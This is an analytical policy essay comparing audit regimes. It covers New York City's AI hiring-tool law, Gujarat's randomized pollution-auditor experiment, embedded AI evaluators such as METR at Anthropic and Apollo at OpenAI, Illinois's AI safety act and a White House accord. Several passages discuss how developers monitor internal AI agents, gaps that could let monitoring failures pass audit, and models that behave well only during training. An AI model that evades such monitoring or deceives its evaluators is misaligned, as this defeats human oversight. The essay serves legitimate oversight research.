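In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's procedures, and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. They also repeated the department's check of 32 companies' published audits.

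The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody has fully investigated. They concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The department found fewer problems partly because its staff did not use their own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

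The 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Both checks therefore covered companies that had accepted the law applied to them. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit was not on the lists, although its violation would be more serious than a faulty table.

The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but it received only two in the whole period (Hoodline, 2026). This may be partly because complaining was difficult. DLA Piper notes that 75% of the test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The department's website also did not explain how to complain about a hiring tool.

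In June 2025, while the review was under way, the department's commissioner told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". The commissioner added that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). This lack of expertise and resources is a fair excuse for weak technical reviews, but not for unclear instructions on a website.

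The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, get technical help, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have seen little evidence either way, because not all complaints reached it and it did not search for violations itself.

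The city's approach has changed somewhat in 2026. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with an online complaint portal.

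### Why the law catches so little

The law's greatest weakness is that each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Suppose two employers rent the same tool. The first gives the tool's score a weight of 50%, an interview 30% and references 20%. The law covers this employer because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives the score and the interview 50% each, so the law does not apply. Both could reject the same applicant because of the same low score. The first employer could also escape the law by rewriting its hiring policy, even if its managers kept choosing people the same way. An outsider could more easily check a measure such as company revenue, which Illinois's AI safety law uses to determine which developers it covers.

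Complaints cannot make up for this, because a rejected applicant does not know her score, how much it counted or how other applicants did. The employer's required notice may be the only way she learns that a tool was used. An employer that skips both the audit and the notice is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that skips only the audit. The proposed portal would make complaining easier, but it would not help applicants find out that they have grounds for a complaint.

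Sources disagree on whether the department may look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law doesn't give it this power, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department has the power but rarely uses it. The auditors' reading is more convincing, because anyone can read an employer's careers page, and WilmerHale lists issuing subpoenas among the commissioner's general powers.

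Even full compliance would give employers only one set of ratios a year, which is much less than monitoring. A vendor could change its model the week after the audit, and the old figures would stay on the website for months. The ratios can also hide discrimination even on the day of the audit, because the rules let an auditor combine data from many employers and do not require separate results for each job. In this invented example, a tool favours men for one job and women for another.

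| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Receptionist | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 1.00 |

The audit would report a perfect 1.00, even though the tool treats one sex badly in each job. This problem also occurs in practice. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of hiring tools that pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

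For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 10%, that comparison may reveal little about who gets an interview. Auditors can also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, auditors left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also allows an audit to exclude particular periods if the employer discloses this.

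An employer that wanted to monitor its tool would calculate selection rates for each job every month, repeat the calculation whenever the vendor updated the model, and record how it responded when a rate changed. Small employers could pool their results through the vendor.

### What the law achieved

The law did create a public record where none had existed. Within a month of the law's start, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, 14 from employers and five from vendors. The Comptroller's auditors could repeat the department's check, and so expose its failure as enforcer, only because the companies had posted their results.

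Firms have also begun to offer audits under the law. One of them, Eticas.ai, built software to automate the required calculations. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two of its staff, describes the problems they had with the law's data requirements and metrics. They published it so that other cities could write better rules.

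Although Wright and colleagues criticize the law, they think its most useful effect may be inside companies, where it makes employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased, and the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

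Connecticut has copied parts of the law but not the audit requirement. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants about a tool, its purpose and the data it uses, but they don't have to test it for bias (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Skipping the audit saves employers money, but it leaves applicants with even less information about whether a tool is fair than they would have under New York City's law.

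### A register, and an enforcer that looks

A better law would start with a register of everyone it might cover. Wright and colleagues suggest applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting all audits in one place. Employers that believed they were exempt could still be required to register and explain why. Missing audits would then be visible, and an employer that wrongly claimed an exemption would have filed a false statement.

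However, a register that depends on honest entries has the same weakness as the present law. City & State (2026) reported that New York City's yearly list of the algorithmic tools its own agencies use relies on the agencies to report them. The department would need to check the register's entries against records kept for other purposes, such as employers' software contracts and vendors' customer lists.

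The enforcer also has to look for violations without waiting for complaints, and could start with a random sample. Suppose the department picked 200 employers that had registered nothing, asked each for its software contracts and a demonstration of how it screens applicants, and found that 30 were using a covered tool. It could then estimate that about 15% of unregistered employers were breaking the law, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Neither the Cornell researchers nor the Comptroller could produce that figure. The department could repeat the sample each year to see whether enforcement was working.

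## Factory audits in Gujarat: what changes when the auditor is independent

In most audits, the organisation being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors of factories. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often passed plants that were over the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors did this far less often, and the plants polluted less.

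### Why the old audits were unreliable

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, for about a day each time, and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor then sends a standard report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules looked strict. The regulator certified the auditors and renewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure.

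But the low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Plants that named a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and writing down acceptable figures. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

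### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant hires one | The researchers assign one at random |
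| Payment | The plant pays whatever price it negotiates | A central pool pays 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors know of | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

For the re-checks, staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. A 20% chance is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one of them gets checked is

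1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the re-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the re-check readings to make pollutants comparable, and averaging the results. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, but an auditor who fell from the top group to the bottom one earned 17,500 rupees less per audit.

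Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced re-checks at some plants still under the old rules. These re-checks did not affect anyone's pay. They let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

### Fewer false readings and less pollution

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

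Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the old and new rules and still found more truthful reporting under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had reduced theirs the most. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for plants far above the limit. If the regulator had been unwilling to act on the reports, more honest auditing might not have reduced air or water pollution.

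The new rules did not make more plants file an audit. About 30% of plants in each group filed none in the first year, and the share was similar in the second. Making auditors independent does not help when a company skips the audit, as many employers in New York may have done. Plants also knew the dates of the auditors' visits under both systems, so a manager could have run the pollution controls properly only on those days.

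### Which change deserves the credit

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the experiment gives strong evidence that the package as a whole caused the improvement. It can't show how much each part contributed, since every plant under the new rules got the same package. Some other evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment.

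Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. Re-checks alone would leave the auditor with a reason to seem lenient, because the plant could still decide whether to rehire the firm. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the work costs would still skip measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but a government that copied only one part could not cite the experiment as proof that that part works on its own.

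Auditors of the plants under the old rules were certified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their licence, but 29% of the audits still contained false passes. These safeguards were not enough by themselves.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

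OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give each assessor "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what its assessment needs (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge.

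| | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | A random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | A central pool | Donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Donors fund METR; unclear for the others |
| What can the evaluator see? | The plant and its emissions, on three visits | Internal tools, staff and extensive non-public data | Agreed models, records, monitoring systems and staff |
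| Who can redact? | Nobody edits the readings for the plant | Anthropic, for non-public information | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can end the work? | Not the plant | Anthropic | Presumably OpenAI; Apollo's pilot is due to last four months |

METR is in a better position than Gujarat's old auditors because it takes no fee from the companies. But Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, much as a plant in Gujarat chose its auditor and could hire a different one the following year.

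The rules on publishing evaluators' reports have improved. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. Anthropic has now given up any veto over METR's reports, according to Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. At OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

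One weakness of Apollo's terms, however, is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction would matter in a case like the 27 June alert at OpenAI, when on-call staff let a test continue. The log would show the alert, but perhaps only the staff could explain their decision.

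### What access revealed, and what readers could not see

METR's first report under the new arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and did not cover the company's monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate.

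Access to the private version of Anthropic's report let METR compare it with the public one. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

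But readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

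The redactions soon caused a dispute in Britain, where Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report. White (2026) declined on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

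### The trade-off between independence and access

Evaluators want to work inside AI companies because many failures are invisible from outside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Short visits have already found faults of this kind. According to METR's *Updates*, testers in two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents.

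No law yet lets METR demand this access, so METR needs the companies' consent, whereas plants in Gujarat had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose no fee, but it would lose data it cannot get anywhere else. That risk could make METR more cautious than the risk of losing a fee would.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison with banking because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. It accepts free tokens for using the companies' models, which Gyges counts as payment because tokens are what the companies sell. METR has also received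 $10 million through a programme at the research institute RAND whose funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic.

Parts of this argument are weaker than others. Gyges admits having no proof that the RAND money was meant for METR from the start, and METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't remove. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic on the early-warning threshold, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have been unlikely to do. But Anthropic could easily tolerate that disagreement, and nobody knows how either organization would respond to a finding that might delay a major release.

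The Gujarat experiment is relevant to the argument over METR's character. The same audit firms reported more truthfully under one set of terms than under another, so it would be a mistake to rely on the professionalism of METR's staff, however real it is. Long embedding may also add a pressure that the experiment did not test, since Gujarat's auditors spent three days a year at a plant, while METR's team had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

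### Too few evaluators

According to Gyges, METR has about 35 staff and Anthropic has thousands. The six people with access to Anthropic are therefore about a sixth of METR, which is also working at OpenAI. Apollo is committing a team of six to OpenAI alone. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement, written from METR's point of view, that METR and similar groups are "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

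Money may not be the main obstacle for much longer, since METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Trained people are harder to find. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for example because a model behaves well only while it is in training. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

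The shortage makes automated help tempting, and METR spent most of its free tokens at Anthropic on analysing data. This lets a small team do more, but it also makes the evaluator partly dependent on the product of the company it is evaluating, and it risks errors like those the AI reviewers made in METR's Hugging Face investigation.

### Pooled funding, assigned auditors and accreditation

A government could try applying Gujarat's audit reforms to AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would choose the evaluator, pay a fixed fee and order re-checks.

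Pooled funding would change less than it did in Gujarat, because METR already refuses the companies' cash. It would still help with Gyges's objections, because the fund could buy tokens at the normal price and a compulsory levy would not depend on donors who own shares in a developer. It could also pay evaluators who cannot support themselves on donations. But a fund would not give anyone the right to enter a company, so a law or binding contract would have to provide that right.

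Assigning evaluators at random would directly address the problem of developers choosing their own, but it would be difficult with so few evaluators. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year, and more volunteered for the new system than it needed. OpenAI's assessors also have different skills. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and under random assignment it could end up checking a company's incident reports. A developer would also object to revealing its most valuable secrets to an organisation it had not vetted. The outside body could partly address these problems by drawing only from evaluators qualified for the task and letting the developer reject one for a stated conflict or security problem.

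Accreditation is the most familiar of the three. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the securities regulator had supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Gujarat's certificates suggest that accrediting AI evaluators would also achieve little unless someone re-checked their work. Strict rules on personal ties, like those for accountants, might also exclude many of the few people qualified to evaluate AI systems. Illinois's AI safety law contains independence rules, and the White House accord commits its signatories to using outside auditors or evaluators.

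*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies start now with voluntary arrangements that include continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating urgent findings. The first subjects would include how companies monitor their internal AI agents and limit what those agents can do. This is a practical way to train evaluators and learn what they need to see, but it leaves the company in charge of selection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

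### A chimney reading and an AI assessment

Gujarat's auditors measured a known pollutant against a legal limit, and a second team could check their reading by measuring the same chimney with the same equipment. Much of what AI evaluators examine has neither an agreed limit nor a repeatable measurement.

Two evaluators could honestly report very different numbers, so a gap between them would not show that either had deliberately skewed its result. For example, METR calculated from an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Paying evaluators for agreement with a re-check, as in Gujarat, could just teach them to use the same method as the re-check.

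Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring this risk. METR had earlier stated, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that companies could learn from one another and outside scientists could judge whether an evaluator had been incompetent or too friendly to the company.

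The objection is much weaker for monitoring than for predictions about future models. Logs record whether a filter ran on the contractor platforms, when an alert fired and how many hours passed before someone stopped a test, so a second evaluator can check them again. These checks still need a standard, such as how quickly staff must respond, but a regulator could write one without first settling how dangerous AI will become.

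Publishing the evidence would let many people check the auditor's work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but in Anthropic's case redactions prevent most of this checking. A second evaluator could instead work under the same confidentiality terms as METR, repeat a random sample of its analysis and publish only whether the results agreed. In Gujarat, after the first year, the regulator likewise received only a summary of how accurate the auditors had been.

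## Illinois's AI safety law and the White House accord: outside auditors for large developers

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, mostly to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Six companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of that year. Those auditors are supposed to check the companies' monitoring itself, but no law requires the companies to keep their promise.

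Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### Which developers need an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The Act calls such a company a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework and an audit, but smaller ones must still report critical safety incidents to the state.

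Illinois's law also creates a public register, which New York City's hiring law lacks. From January 2027, a large developer must file a yearly disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. An unregistered developer risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements, incident reports, and transparency reports on new models |
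| 1 January 2028 | The duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and the duty to hire an auditor every year |
| 1 January 2029 | Yearly state reports with anonymised information on incidents |

A company that becomes a large developer after 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could argue that hiring an auditor in December 2028 is enough for that year, in which case its first audit report might not appear until 2029.

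### What the auditor must examine

Each year the auditor performs "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section in question is Section 10, which requires a large developer to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses
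- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, but the developer decides what that approach is. The subjects include how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights, identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight.

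In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority.

### Whether the audit reaches monitoring and incident reporting

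The audit covers monitoring only indirectly. The Act does not require a developer to keep logs, screen a given share of use or answer alerts within a set time. If a developer commits to these things in its framework, the auditor can check them. The assessment of internal controls may also let the auditor examine monitoring, because it is hard to judge whether a company follows its process for identifying incidents without looking at how it monitors. But a developer could argue that the assessment covers only the controls that keep it in compliance with Section 10, which does not require any particular monitoring.

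The audit mostly leaves out incident reporting, because it covers only Section 10 and the duty to report incidents to the state is in Section 15. An auditor could check whether staff followed the response process in the framework, but would have no clear duty to check whether the company told the state on time or left something out. This matters because a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but does not have to.

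Section 17 could lead a court to read the audit duty more broadly. It lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of the Illinois one, but only if the federal rule requires "audits of its assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting" at least as strict as those in the Act, which suggests the drafters thought their own audit covered incident reporting. The narrow reading is still better, because Section 10 creates the audit and states its scope, while Section 17 only sets conditions for a federal substitute. Legislators could settle the question by changing "this Section" to "this Act" in the sentence that creates the audit.

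Even the broad reading would leave out most of the events that matter for monitoring. Illinois defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, and the Hugging Face break-in probably did not meet that definition. An auditor who checked OpenAI's reporting in July 2026 against the Illinois definition could have concluded that the company had nothing to report.

The state may depend more on employees than on auditors to learn about unreported incidents. The Act protects employees who work on incident risks if they tell the state about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on the company's response. This approach is more promising than New York City's reliance on complaints because rejected job applicants, unlike safety engineers, usually don't know what happened.

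### How a thin framework could get a clean audit

Suppose two developers differ only in what they wrote in their frameworks. Both screen 20% of the runs in which an AI agent can reach the internet, and at each company one severe alert goes unread for nine days.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise on coverage | Monitor internal use in proportion to risk | Screen every run in which an agent can reach the internet |
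| What the auditor finds | A memo explaining why 20% is proportionate | 80% of those runs had no screening |
| Promise on alerts | Qualified staff review alerts as appropriate | Staff read every severe alert within an hour |
| What the auditor finds | Staff reviewed every alert | One severe alert waited nine days |
| Conclusion | Substantially complied | Two material deviations |

Developer A followed its framework fully, and its auditor did nothing wrong. The framework is public, so a careful reader could notice that it promises very little. But most customers and journalists will read the auditor's conclusion and decide that Developer A is the safer company.

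The Act also gives developers a financial reason to write thin frameworks, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of keeping each testable promise in a given year, and that the promises are independent. With 40 promises, the chance that it breaks at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

With four promises it is 19%. Many of those breaches would be too small to count as material, but a lawyer who saw these figures would still recommend promising less. A developer can also weaken a promise it is struggling to keep, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

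Anthropic's contractor platforms show how this could happen without bad intent. The Act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders access to a model mainly so they can help research, develop or evaluate it. Contractors who judge a model's answers for training would probably fall under that exclusion. If a framework used the same definition and promised biological filters on all deployed models, an auditor could report full compliance while 50,000 contractors used the models without filters.

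Auditing a company against its own framework would still expose a developer that published an impressive framework and ignored it, which outsiders can rarely detect now. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so if a recognised standard for monitoring appeared, developers would have to explain how they were dealing with it. But until a standard or a regulator sets a minimum, auditors can only hold a developer to the commitments in its own framework.

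### Access, independence and publication

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable for material that a rival or a hostile government would want, but they also make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the work. Repeat audits were an important part of the reform in Gujarat.

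Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. The Act does not require companies to change auditors after some years, and it does not provide for re-checks. New York City bars anyone who helped to develop a hiring tool from auditing it, but Illinois does not explicitly ban auditors from auditing controls they helped to design. The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" may fill that gap, since accountants have long had similar rules.

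Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general or the agency can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions then.

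This could keep the most useful findings about monitoring from the state. If an auditor reports that nobody screens a certain type of agent, the developer can argue that publishing the finding would help intruders, and it may well be right. That risk would justify withholding the finding from the public, but not from the official who has to enforce the law.

The developer must keep the unredacted audit report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. It must keep other redacted information for five years. The Act has no similar rule for the logs and alerts that the auditor examined, so an investigator reading the report in 2033 might be unable to check its conclusions.

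Only the attorney general can sue for violations, which include skipping the audit, failing to report an incident and not following the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and most companies that train frontier models are far larger. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models is at least €15 million. A developer would probably worry more about the published report of a violation than about the fine.

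### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. The administration's December statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI.

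The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
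4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the accord, the outside auditor has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This is a better task than the one in the Illinois law, because it covers monitoring even if the company's framework doesn't mention it. The accord also covers training, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. But "as intended" presumably means as the company intended, so a company that intends to screen 20% of its agents' runs, and does so, would pass.

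The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
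| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A review of its compliance by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore comes a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably use. An auditor that started early could help write those standards, but would then be judging its own work. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet its commitment without any audit in 2027.

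The White House has also changed its description of the auditor's job. In September, the auditor was to check the companies' monitoring. Under the December statement, as reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". An outside firm that ran part of a company's monitoring might be useful, but it could not give an independent opinion on how well that monitoring worked.

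It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. The September text accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could say that their agreements with METR already satisfy it, although METR has been careful not to call its work auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but is right about the accord's wording.

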